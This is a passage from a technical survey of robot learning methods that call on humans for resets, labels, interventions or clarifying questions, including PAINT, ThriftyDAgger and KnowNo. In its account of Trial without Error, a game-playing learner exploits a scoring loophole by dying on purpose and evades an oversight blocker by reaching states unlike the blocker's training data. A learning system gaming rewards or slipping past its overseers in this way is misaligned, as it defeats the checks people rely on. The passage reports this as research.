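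Because a stuck robot would receive this low reward forever, getting stuck has a value of (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ). The robot can use this value immediately, without having to stay stuck to learn it. To identify stuck states, it uses the person's labels where it has them and the classifier for everything since the last reset.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Staying at the goal is worth 100 points and getting stuck is worth −10. A shortcut with a 10% chance of getting stuck is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, so the robot would accept a detour of up to 11 extra steps to avoid that risk. With ε = 0 it would still accept 10, because the main deterrent is the reward it would lose by getting stuck, and the margin ε adds little.

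Xie and colleagues prove that if actions always have the same result and ε is above 0, any action that keeps the robot in reversible states has a higher value than any action that doesn't. When results depend on chance and γ = 0.99, the proof covers only dangerous actions that leave the robot stuck more than 99% of the time, so it doesn't cover an action that makes a plate fall off a cup three times in ten.

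The experiments didn't quite follow the proof either. The paper's appendix lists the margin ε as 0 for two tasks and −0.1 for the two arm tasks. A negative margin would make being stuck better than the worst normal outcome, so −0.1 is probably the penalty reward itself.

### Asking after the accident

The robot also uses the classifier to decide when to ask for help. If the classifier's estimate for the current state falls below 0.5, the robot stops the task, moves at random (for 300 steps in the arm tasks), and then requests a reset. The random movements provide more varied examples of stuck states, and without them the robot learned less efficiently in the maze. They are harmless in simulation, but a real arm that has just knocked over a glass could do more damage in 300 random steps.

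The Barcelona robot asks before a risky action, so the teacher can prevent the accident, while a robot with PAINT asks once it is already stuck, and the person repairs the scene. Only the penalty helps the PAINT robot avoid the next accident. Asking this late is reasonable if somebody can pick up a fallen mug, but much less so if the mug breaks. It does require less of the person's attention, because nobody has to judge a proposed action and a stuck robot can wait.

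A false alarm causes an unnecessary reset, but a missed accident can waste far more training, because the robot then practises in vain until the next scheduled reset, up to 200,000 steps later in the mug task. Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier can miss accidents when the robot first meets irreversible states late in training, before the classifier has any examples of them. In the mug task, they gave it 1,000 examples of irreversible states in advance so that it would not start with none.

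### A bound too loose to be useful

Errors in the classifier lead to errors in the policy. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

Q(learned policy) ≥ Q(best policy) − 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

Q is the expected total reward after a given action in a given state, R_max is the highest reward, and δ is the classifier's largest error in any state.

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of 0 and a classifier error of 0.01, the maximum loss under the formula is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 200 points. The best possible policy can earn at most 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90 of the 100 points, the classifier would need an error of at most 0.0005 in every state, including states the robot never visits.

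The classifier in the maze fell far short of that. It correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked all other areas as irreversible, including safe ones. Its largest error was therefore above 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of more than 10,000 points. The robot still learned the task, and the mistake helped by keeping it away from areas it didn't need.

### Results on four simulated tasks

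The table shows averages over five training runs. The running robot is the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must keep to a changing target speed.

| Task | How the robot gets stuck | Scheduled resets | Resets used | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | Falls into a trench | Every 500 steps | About 400 | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug | Drops it outside a boundary | Every 200,000 steps | 80 | 1,021 |
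| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | Every 100,000 steps | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running | Flips onto its back | None | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the arm tasks, the robot needed roughly 100 resets in 3 million steps, and it asked for them less often as training went on. Telrandhe and Sharma's real arm takes about 17 steps a second. At that speed, 3 million steps would take about 50 hours, with one reset about every half hour on average.

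MEDAL, which has no rule for requesting help, used only ten resets but made no meaningful progress. In the maze, two safe-learning methods needed a label for each of the 200,000 steps. The running robot needed about as many resets as a version that received a correct label at every step, so the classifier's mistakes had little effect on the number of resets.

In their introduction, Xie and colleagues write that PAINT needs up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier algorithms, but they don't say which algorithm they used for this comparison. It may be ordinary reinforcement learning with frequent resets. In the mug task, their version of that baseline reset the scene every 2,000 steps, or 1,500 times in 3 million steps, which is 15 times PAINT's 100 interventions. The same calculation for the peg task, with a reset every 1,000 steps, gives a factor of 24. If this is the right comparison,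 the figure measures PAINT's advantage over a method that doesn't try to limit resets.

The person also has to provide labels, which could take longer than the resets. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, so 124 of them would take about 18 minutes. If we assume a modest five seconds per label, the 2,083 labels in the peg task would take almost three hours.

Xie and colleagues reduced this work in the maze by having the robot request labels only for states where the classifier was unsure. The robot then needed fewer than 100 labels and succeeded about as often. They didn't test this on the arm tasks.

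### Which parts of the method matter

Several further tests changed one part of PAINT at a time:

- **Recent states without labels.** When the robot treated these as reversible and ignored the classifier's estimate, its success rate on the mug task fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.
- **The trigger for asking.** A robot that asked whenever it expected little future reward needed about half as many resets on the mug task, but it never performed as well.
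- **The threshold.** Of five values from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.5 worked well on every task tested. At 0.9 the robot sometimes did worse.
- **Random disturbances.** In the maze, the robot coped with disturbances half as large as its largest movements but failed when they were equally large.

### Leave No Trace: a learned way back

The second result in this list resembles an older approach that also judges a state by a learned value. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return the robot to the start. Before each action, the robot estimates how well the reset policy could bring it back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the robot can safely go further from the start.

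The robot runs this check without a person and requests a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, allowing one failure reduced manual resets by 64% compared with resetting after every attempt. Allowing four reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, but the reward fell by up to a quarter because a truly stuck robot learns nothing while it keeps trying.

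A robot that fails to return to its starting state isn't necessarily stuck. Early in training, the reset policy often fails because it hasn't learned much. This probably explains why Leave No Trace needed significantly more resets than PAINT in Xie and colleagues' arm tasks. But Leave No Trace doesn't need anyone to label states, only a way to check whether the robot is back at the start, which is easy in a simulator and harder with real cameras.

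The check before each action can also be wrong, especially in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks to make the estimate, and the robot used the lowest of the 20 values. With only one network, the robot failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many resets.

They also point out that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. PAINT has the same weakness because it penalizes every irreversible state equally. The Barcelona method does set a separate acceptable risk for each kind of damage.

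### Estimating reversibility without labels

A robot can also learn about reversibility from the order of events. In any recording, a whole plate comes before a broken one, while a mug moves from left to right about as often as from right to left. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to predict which of two states from the same run came first. A change is probably irreversible if the network can predict the order with near certainty, and probably reversible if it does no better than chance.

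The robot can use this estimate to penalize actions or to reject them before taking them. In a simulated world where walking on grass spoils it, a robot that rejected irreversible actions learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, though more slowly. But the estimate came from earlier random walks, so the damage had already happened during those walks. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a learner with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 test levels.

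The weakness of this approach is that order can also reflect habit. If a robot always carries a mug from the table to the shelf and never back, the move looks irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by having the robot vary its behaviour. An action that can never be undone scores 0, and they prove that an action the robot can undo within K steps scores at least ρᴷ/2, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the robot ever chooses an action.

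The guarantee weakens quickly as actions take more moves to undo. In one Sokoban position, undoing a push takes 17 moves. If the robot has four possible moves and chooses at random 10% of the time, ρ is 0.025 and the guaranteed score is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which is too small for any network to distinguish from 0. The estimates in Sokoban were still accurate, so the method works better than the proof guarantees.

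Xie and colleagues added a request rule to this method and compared it with PAINT. The modified method needed significantly more resets than PAINT in the arm tasks, which suggests that one or two thousand labels from a person provided information that the order of events did not.

A newer method, *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), needs neither labels nor a neural network. It records how often the learner returns to a state within a fixed number of steps after each action. When an action looks much worse than expected, the program also puts the learner back where it was. In a small grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from putting the learner back, which a simulator can do automatically, but on a real table a person would have to pick up the mug.

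### Practising with fewer resets in 2025 and 2026

Robots now often start from large pretrained models and already have some skill at handling objects, but they still get stuck. When Wu and colleagues gave every method a budget of 1,000 resets, resetting the scenes the robot could not recover by itself worked better than a learned reset in the style of Leave No Trace.

Their program recognised these scenes using hand-written rules and exact object positions from the simulator. A real robot would need to recognise them from camera images, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. PAINT's classifier does a similar job, but in the arm tasks it also received exact positions from the simulator.

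Less frequent resets can also make a robot more capable, as long as they aren't too rare. Wu and colleagues compared resetting before every task with resetting every four tasks. With fewer resets, the robot saw more kinds of disorder during training, and one model's success rate rose from 55% to 64% on scenes with touching or overlapping objects, which it hadn't practised on in either case.

Telrandhe and Sharma's rule of calling for help after two failures in a row resembles the one in Leave No Trace. On their real arm, they found no sign that one failure made the next more likely. The arm placed its cube correctly in 62% of attempts that followed a failed placement and in 60% of all attempts, so a run of failures was a poor sign that the arm was stuck. Using a camera to check whether the cube was still within reach was more useful, but this works only for the kinds of accident that somebody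 has anticipated.

Other recent systems have an AI agent manage the practice. In *ENPIRE* (2026), the agent restores the scene after each attempt by calling ready-made robot skills, and it can start the next attempt just before the hardest part, such as inserting a pin. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses models that understand both images and text to run the practice loop without regular resets. Such agents can save a person a lot of routine tidying, but they can't help a robot fetch a part that has rolled out of its reach.

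*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets along with any backup systems and interventions, because a robot that needs few resets may still depend on a prepared workspace or expert corrections. For PAINT's mug task, this record would list 80 resets, 1,021 labels, 100 demonstrations and the 1,000 examples of irreversible states supplied before training.

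## Robots that call an operator when a state looks new or risky

A robot with PAINT calls a person once it is stuck. The robot in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls earlier, when its situation looks unfamiliar or it predicts that it will fail. The teacher is an operator who takes over the controls, steers the arm through the difficulty and returns control to the robot. Each call interrupts the operator's other work, so the operator sets in advance how often the robot may call.

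The robot learns by imitation, training neural networks on demonstrations to choose the action the operator would have chosen. A robot trained only on demonstrations does badly once it drifts from the demonstrated paths, because nobody has shown it how to get back. The operator's interventions supply those examples. ThriftyDAgger has the robot decide when the operator should step in, whereas an earlier method, HG-DAgger, requires the operator to watch constantly and make that decision.

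### Novelty and risk

The robot measures novelty by the disagreement among five networks, much as SAVED does. It trains each network on a different random sample of the operator's data and uses the variance of their output movements as the novelty score.

Familiar states can be difficult too. Every demonstration of putting a ring over a cylinder includes the moment when the two must line up, but a small error there still ruins the attempt. A further network therefore estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will reach the goal on its own after taking action a in state s. The risk is

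Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The discount is 0.9999 per step, so a success 175 steps away still counts for 98% of its value, and the score is close to an ordinary probability of failure.

Recovery RL inspired ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate but predicts only constraint violations, so it can miss a peg that has rolled out of reach. ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of success, which should drop to zero when the peg is lost and trigger a call. Both estimates depend on the robot's current skill, so a high risk in ThriftyDAgger may mean either a dead end or a step the robot hasn't mastered, and the operator has to work out which.

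### A budget of interventions

The operator sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot should call. The robot then sets its novelty and risk thresholds at the (1 − α)-quantile of the values from states it has visited under its own control. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 visited states, it calls when the novelty or risk is higher than in 990 of them. It recalculates the thresholds after every attempt.

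The operator keeps control until two conditions hold:

- The robot's proposed action differs from the operator's by less than the average difference in earlier states under human control.
- The risk is below the median of the states the robot has visited.

Like Ak and colleagues' stirring robot, this robot therefore has two thresholds. It calls the operator when the risk is high and resumes control only once the risk has fallen much lower.

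The budget doesn't limit the risk. A robot that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand attempts both call the operator in roughly the riskiest 1% of their states. The Barcelona method instead fixes the acceptable risk and lets the number of questions vary. An operator who needs a certain level of safety from ThriftyDAgger would have to find the right budget by trial and error.

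### Putting a ring over a cylinder

In the main simulated test, which Hoque and colleagues call peg insertion, an arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a cylinder. The interactive methods started from 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps, with a budget of 1% for ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which the robot calls when it predicts that the operator would act differently. The last column shows how often the trained robot succeeded without help:

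| Method | Interventions | Practice steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 26% | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 9% | 49% |

Both triggers mattered. With a budget of 1%, the operator still controlled the arm for 42% of the practice, because the budget limits the number of calls, not their length. Interventions lasted an average of 49 steps, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger. The robot therefore learned from 2.4 times as many corrective actions as with HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, it again used more human actions but did no better (52%, compared with 56% for HG-DAgger).

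Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I the number of human actions in each, and L the time lost in switching attention, measured in steps. With the figures above, the burden is 84 · (L + 49) for ThriftyDAgger and 124 · (L + 14) for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is less work only if each switch costs more than about 60 steps, or two minutes at the pace of the participants in the later user study. That is plausible for somebody absorbed in writing, but not for somebody already sitting at the controls. However, the formula leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires.

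When the trained robot could still call for help, it succeeded in all 20 test runs, and the operator performed about a fifth of the actions.

### Routing a real cable

Hoque and colleagues also had a da Vinci surgical robot, guided only by camera images, lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 practice steps, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 runs with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A robot trained only on the demonstrations never succeeded. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded every time, with six interventions in 15 runs.

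The operator also intervened a similar number of times during practice, 27 with ThriftyDAgger and 31 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's main advantage was that nobody had to decide when to step in. The test involved little danger because the software stopped the arm from moving into the pegs.

### One operator and three robots

The user study shows more clearly that constant watching keeps people from doing other things. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between calls they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs of cards. When a chime sounded, they had to stop playing and help the robots in the order they had called. With HG-DAgger, the participants didn't play the card game because they had to watch all three robots.

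Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. The table shows averages:

| Measure | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the robots completed | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Interventions | 7.9 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| Human actions | 179 | 220 | 234 | 198 |
| Pairs of cards found | 33.0 | 20.9 | 17.7 | not played |
| Time steering a robot | 365 s | 415 s | 448 s | 533 s |
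| Length of the session | 626 s | 610 s | 613 s | 793 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs. Participants reported about the same mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and more of both with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger, and felt that SafeDAgger kept calling them in very similar situations.

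Even with ThriftyDAgger, the participants spent 58% of the session steering robots. At that rate, five robots would keep one person busy almost all the time. These robots could also wait safely until the operator was free, which a moving car or an arm holding a slipping plate can't do.

### Operators who step in late

The participants were told to respond at once, but operators often respond late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but not to stay on the path.

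In simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues, human experts intervened late even though nobody had told them to. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the robot would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers therefore ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each intervention was, and use the answers to teach the robot which earlier actions to avoid. This reduced crashes in simulation.

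People also tend to intervene when a robot stops making progress. The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* usually took over when the robot had been stuck for a while, and a single bad movement was a poor predictor of when they would step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices similarly relied on clear signs, such as a robot stopping. Waiting for such signs is good enough when a ring is wedged against a cylinder, but a plate can slide off a table before anyone notices a lack of progress.

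An unrealistic simulated teacher can make the wrong method look best. In *Q-OIL*, testing six learning algorithms with a simulated teacher that stepped in after stalled progress produced exactly the same ranking as testing them with real people. The match was less close when the simulated teacher reacted to single bad actions.

Stepping in promptly isn't always best for learning either. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends helping throughout the first three to five attempts, then leaving the robot alone even when it goes badly off course, and giving another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. This is reasonable inside safe boundaries but would be a poor rule near the edge of a table. The paper notes that people can't follow the procedure strictly, and it used one operator throughout to keep the help consistent.

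### Four hours of vetoes

An operator who must prevent every accident has to check every action. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this approach with programs learning to play Atari video games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have caused a "catastrophe". The program received a penalty for each blocked action, and the game carried out a safe action instead. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and replace the person.

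They chose a different catastrophe for each game:

- In *Pong*, moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level.

Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, to one per 10,000 frames.

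The failures in *Road Runner* came from a loophole in the scoring. By dying at the right moment, the learner could replay the first level and earn more points than on the harder second one. An early blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the learner learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a place that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The problem was partly due to human mistakes in the 20,000 training labels. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels, the retrained blocker let through 95% fewer deaths.

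The blocker has to stay in place permanently, because a penalty alone did not stop the learner from attempting catastrophes. In *Pong*, a learner that had mastered the game still attempted one about once every hundred games, because it kept forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone.

The cost in human time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N the number of catastrophes the blocker must see, and ρ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. For *Pong*, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the learner had become careful, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. Starting with such a careful learner would have raised the cost to about 110 days of continuous watching. A safer learner thus makes it more expensive to train a blocker, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. For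 *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Many dead ends have to be prevented earlier. In the driving puzzle, the mistake is taking the short road, and a veto is useless once the tyre goes flat.

### A blocker that needs less watching

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the hours of oversight. Their learner first builds a model of what its actions do and uses it to plan, and a person vetoes dangerous actions during this early phase. They compared the resulting blocker with one trained while watching an ordinary learner without a model. The test was a small grid world in which the learner had to reach a goal without entering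 the water:

| Steps a person oversaw | Dangerous actions caught, with / without model | Correct decisions, with / without model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 98% | 78% / 57% |
| 750 | 92% / 100% | 85% / 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% / 96% | 89% / 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 86% |

The model mainly reduced false alarms. Prakash and colleagues write that it also helped the blocker catch more dangerous actions on average, but in their figures the blocker caught 98% with the model and 98.5% without it.

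When the model and the blocker were trained on 1,000 steps, the learner entered the water 22 times in 1,200 episodes, compared with 188 times for an ordinary learner without a blocker. This blocker had caught every dangerous action in the test data, so the learner probably reached situations that the test data didn't cover, much as in *Road Runner*.

### Following corrections only where they are consistent

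Operators' corrections can also be inconsistent. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied how people corrected a two-armed robot that plugs in a phone charger. Their corrections were nearly the same each time at one joint of the arm but varied about three times as much at another. A robot that copies every correction learns this variation as part of the skill.

BEE starts with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into proposed movements. A second network learns from past interventions how a person would correct each proposal and how much the corrections vary along each dimension of the movement. As the robot practises, it looks for movements that earn more reward, while trying to keep the following measure below 0.3:

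ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ the robot's movement along dimension i, hᵢ the predicted human correction and σᵢ its predicted spread. If one joint has three times the spread of another, the same deviation counts one ninth as much. The robot therefore stays close to the predicted correction where people agree and experiments more where they don't. The limit is soft, and the robot still exceeded it in some states during training.

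Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, which also learns from corrections but treats all dimensions alike. Each method had the same amount of robot data:

| Task | Success before practice | Success, RLT / BEE | Human control during practice, RLT / BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0% | 58.3% / 100.0% | 22.5% / 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% / 85.0% | 62.1% / 17.0% |
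| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% / 90.0% | 85.3% / 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% / 90.0% | 26.2% / 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% / 91.2% | 49.0% / 30.5% |

Another method, DSRL, averaged 42.1%, but it cannot use human corrections. The imitation method DAgger, which copies the corrections directly, lowered the success rate on the charger task from 90% to 63%.

BEE measures whether corrections are consistent, but consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an operator always approaches the socket at the same bad angle, the robot will treat that angle as reliable. The estimates are also less reliable where there are few corrections, as in dangerous situations that rarely occur. Zhao and colleagues leave the case of several operators to future work.

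### How much help robots needed in 2025 and 2026

Different operators can have very different workloads with the same robot. In *I3L* (2026), three people with varying experience taught an arm to hang up mugs. Over three rounds, the overall share of the work they did themselves fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The second operator still did a larger share at the end than the others had at the start.

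A robot can reduce its user's workload by asking for help only at predictable moments. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed a robot arm for people with motor impairments. It moves towards objects by itself and asks the user to take over just before it grasps or releases something. It calls the user when its wrist camera detects imminent contact and its model is about to open or close the gripper. In a user study, this significantly reduced mental and physical workload compared with steering the arm throughout. However, the robot calls at every grasp, including those it could have managed alone.

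Corrections can also be automated. In a follow-up to UniIntervene, Deng and colleagues reduced the share of practice steps under human control to 0.77%, compared with 54% for a standard method in which a person makes all the corrections. Average success on five real tasks was 90%, compared with 84% for the standard method. But automatic helpers controlled the robot for about 55% of the steps. One helper follows a plan written for the particular task, and without this helper the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested. Preparing the plan took some of the effort saved on corrections, and a person still had to be available to stop the robot in an emergency.

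Waiting for help can take longer than giving it. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an AI agent running laboratory equipment spent 21 minutes of a four-hour run waiting for an operator, including the time the operator spent helping. Some of its requests were to move cables or refill vessels, so better judgement about risk would not have prevented them all.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, far less than the 58% for three robots with ThriftyDAgger. However, this estimate is projected from tests with a single robot, and several robots may call at once. On the most demanding task, each robot needs help about 3% of the time, so if calls are independent, two or more of the ten will need help at the same moment about 4% of the time.

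Adding robots can slow down the overall work if the operators are already busy. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated deliveries by staff alone and by staff with robots. More deliveries arrived late with every robot fleet tested, because staff had to load, receive, clean and sometimes rescue the robots. With two robots, the share of urgent deliveries that arrived late rose by 0.82 percentage points. Daily support work rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to more than an hour and a half with four.

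## A language-model planner that asks when several actions seem right

A robot may be able to perform every available action and still not know which one its user wants. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can't tell which one to take from how new the scene is or how skilled its arm is. If one bowl is metal, the wrong choice may also ruin the microwave. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help when an instruction leaves several actions open.

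KnowNo plans with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can break everyday instructions into steps without the learned rules that the Barcelona robot needs. But it can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its confidence is a poor guide to when the robot should ask for help.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

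Before each step, the robot turns the instruction and the scene into text and proceeds as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The program gives the five options letters in random order and asks the model for the letter of the correct one.
3. The probability that the model assigns to each letter becomes its confidence in that option.
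4. The program discards every option with a confidence below a cut-off.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

A language model assigns a lower probability to a long sentence than to a short one, even when both describe sensible actions. Scoring a letter for each action instead avoids this problem. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked about every instruction with a vague number, such as "a few blocks". When they scored letters, it asked about 79% of these instructions.

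### Conformal prediction

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a known error rate even if the model's confidence is unreliable. It needs calibration cases, which are example instructions for which a person has marked the correct action. For each case i, the program calculates

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's confidence in the correct action yᵢ in situation xᵢ. A high κ means that the model gave the correct action little confidence. The program sorts the N values from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

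⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is q, the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

With 400 calibration cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest value is 0.80, the model gave the correct action a confidence of at least 0.20 in 341 of the 400 cases, and 0.20 becomes the cut-off.

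This works because the κ of a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among the old values. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st value is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. If it is no higher, the correct action passes the cut-off, and the robot either performs it or offers it to the person.

That 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With one set of 400, the true rate would usually lie between about 81% and 88%. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they had, so they used a stricter cut-off. Their formula gives a target error rate of about 11%, which moves the cut-off from the 341st value to roughly the 357th.

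### From an instruction to a question

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates. The instruction was "Can you sort things I like and dislike in blue and green plates?", and the text given to the model listed only some of the person's likes and dislikes.

Suppose the robot has already sorted a pretzel and a pear, only the peanut butter is left, and the list doesn't say whether the person likes it. With invented confidences and the cut-off of 0.20, the options look like this:

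| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the peanut butter on the blue plate | 0.46 | Yes |
| Put the peanut butter on the green plate | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the pretzel on the blue plate | 0.05 | No |
| Put the pear on the green plate | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, and a simple program turns them into the question "Do you like peanut butter or not?" If the answer is yes, the robot uses the blue plate. If the list included peanut butter among the likes, as it did in the test, the model might give the blue plate 0.93, and the robot would act without asking.

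A mistake at any step of a multi-step task spoils the whole task, so Ren and colleagues calibrate with the lowest confidence that the model assigned to the correct action at any step. The permitted error rate then covers the entire task, unlike the Barcelona method's acceptable risk.

### What the questions cost

In simulation, the robot moved blocks and bowls on a table, with 200 trials for each method and kind of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. How often it asked for help depended mainly on the wording of the instruction. It asked for help with 18% of instructions that used unusual names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69% of those that gave a vague position, such as "next to the bowl".

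Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo on real robots with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a limit. They tuned that limit in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often:

| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
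| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm, no questions | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot, no questions | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking questions nearly doubled the number of sorting tasks the robot completed, but a person had to be available for most of them. Even with a permitted error rate of 25%, the robot asked at least once in 46 of 50 tasks. With the Simple Set method it asked in all 50, a difference that could be due to chance.

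Someone also has to label the calibration cases. Labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks. Four hours is about as long as the person in *Trial without Error* spent vetoing actions in an Atari game.

KnowNo needs more help when it uses a weaker language model. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. With that model, KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it asked for help on 86% of them. Ren and colleagues ran this comparison without the real robot.

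### Why the guarantee doesn't prevent a ruined oven

The guarantee covers only whether the robot chooses the action the user intended, so a peg that slips out of the gripper would not count as an error in the calibration. The kitchen robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because its arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person gives the right answer.

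Even for the choice of action, the 15% limit on errors is an average over all tasks, and the calibration counts a spilled drink and a ruined oven as one error each. Suppose one instruction in ten involves an oven or a microwave. A robot that got all of these wrong and 5% of the others would fail 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the time, which is within the limit.

The robot also does not ask when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives 0.95 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave, the plastic bowl falls below the cut-off and the robot puts the metal bowl in without asking. KnowNo does not predict the result of an action or check whether the robot could undo it. One remedy would be to keep a list of irreversible actions and require confirmation for each of them, however confident the model is.

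Lowering the permitted error rate is less practical. For a rate of 0.1%, the formula requires at least 999 calibration cases, which would take nearly four hours to label at the single-step pace. With 999 cases, the cut-off would depend entirely on the case where the model gave the correct action the lowest confidence. If that confidence were close to zero, the robot would ask about nearly everything.

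Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that KnowNo limits the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. For errors that matter even when they are rare, they recommend an independent check, such as a program that tests each plan against fixed rules. A language model may be a poor checker. In a 2023 experiment they describe, GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A rule-based check could stop the robot from putting metal in the microwave, but it can't determine which of two plastic bowls the user wants, so the robot would still need to ask.

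### Asking about the right things

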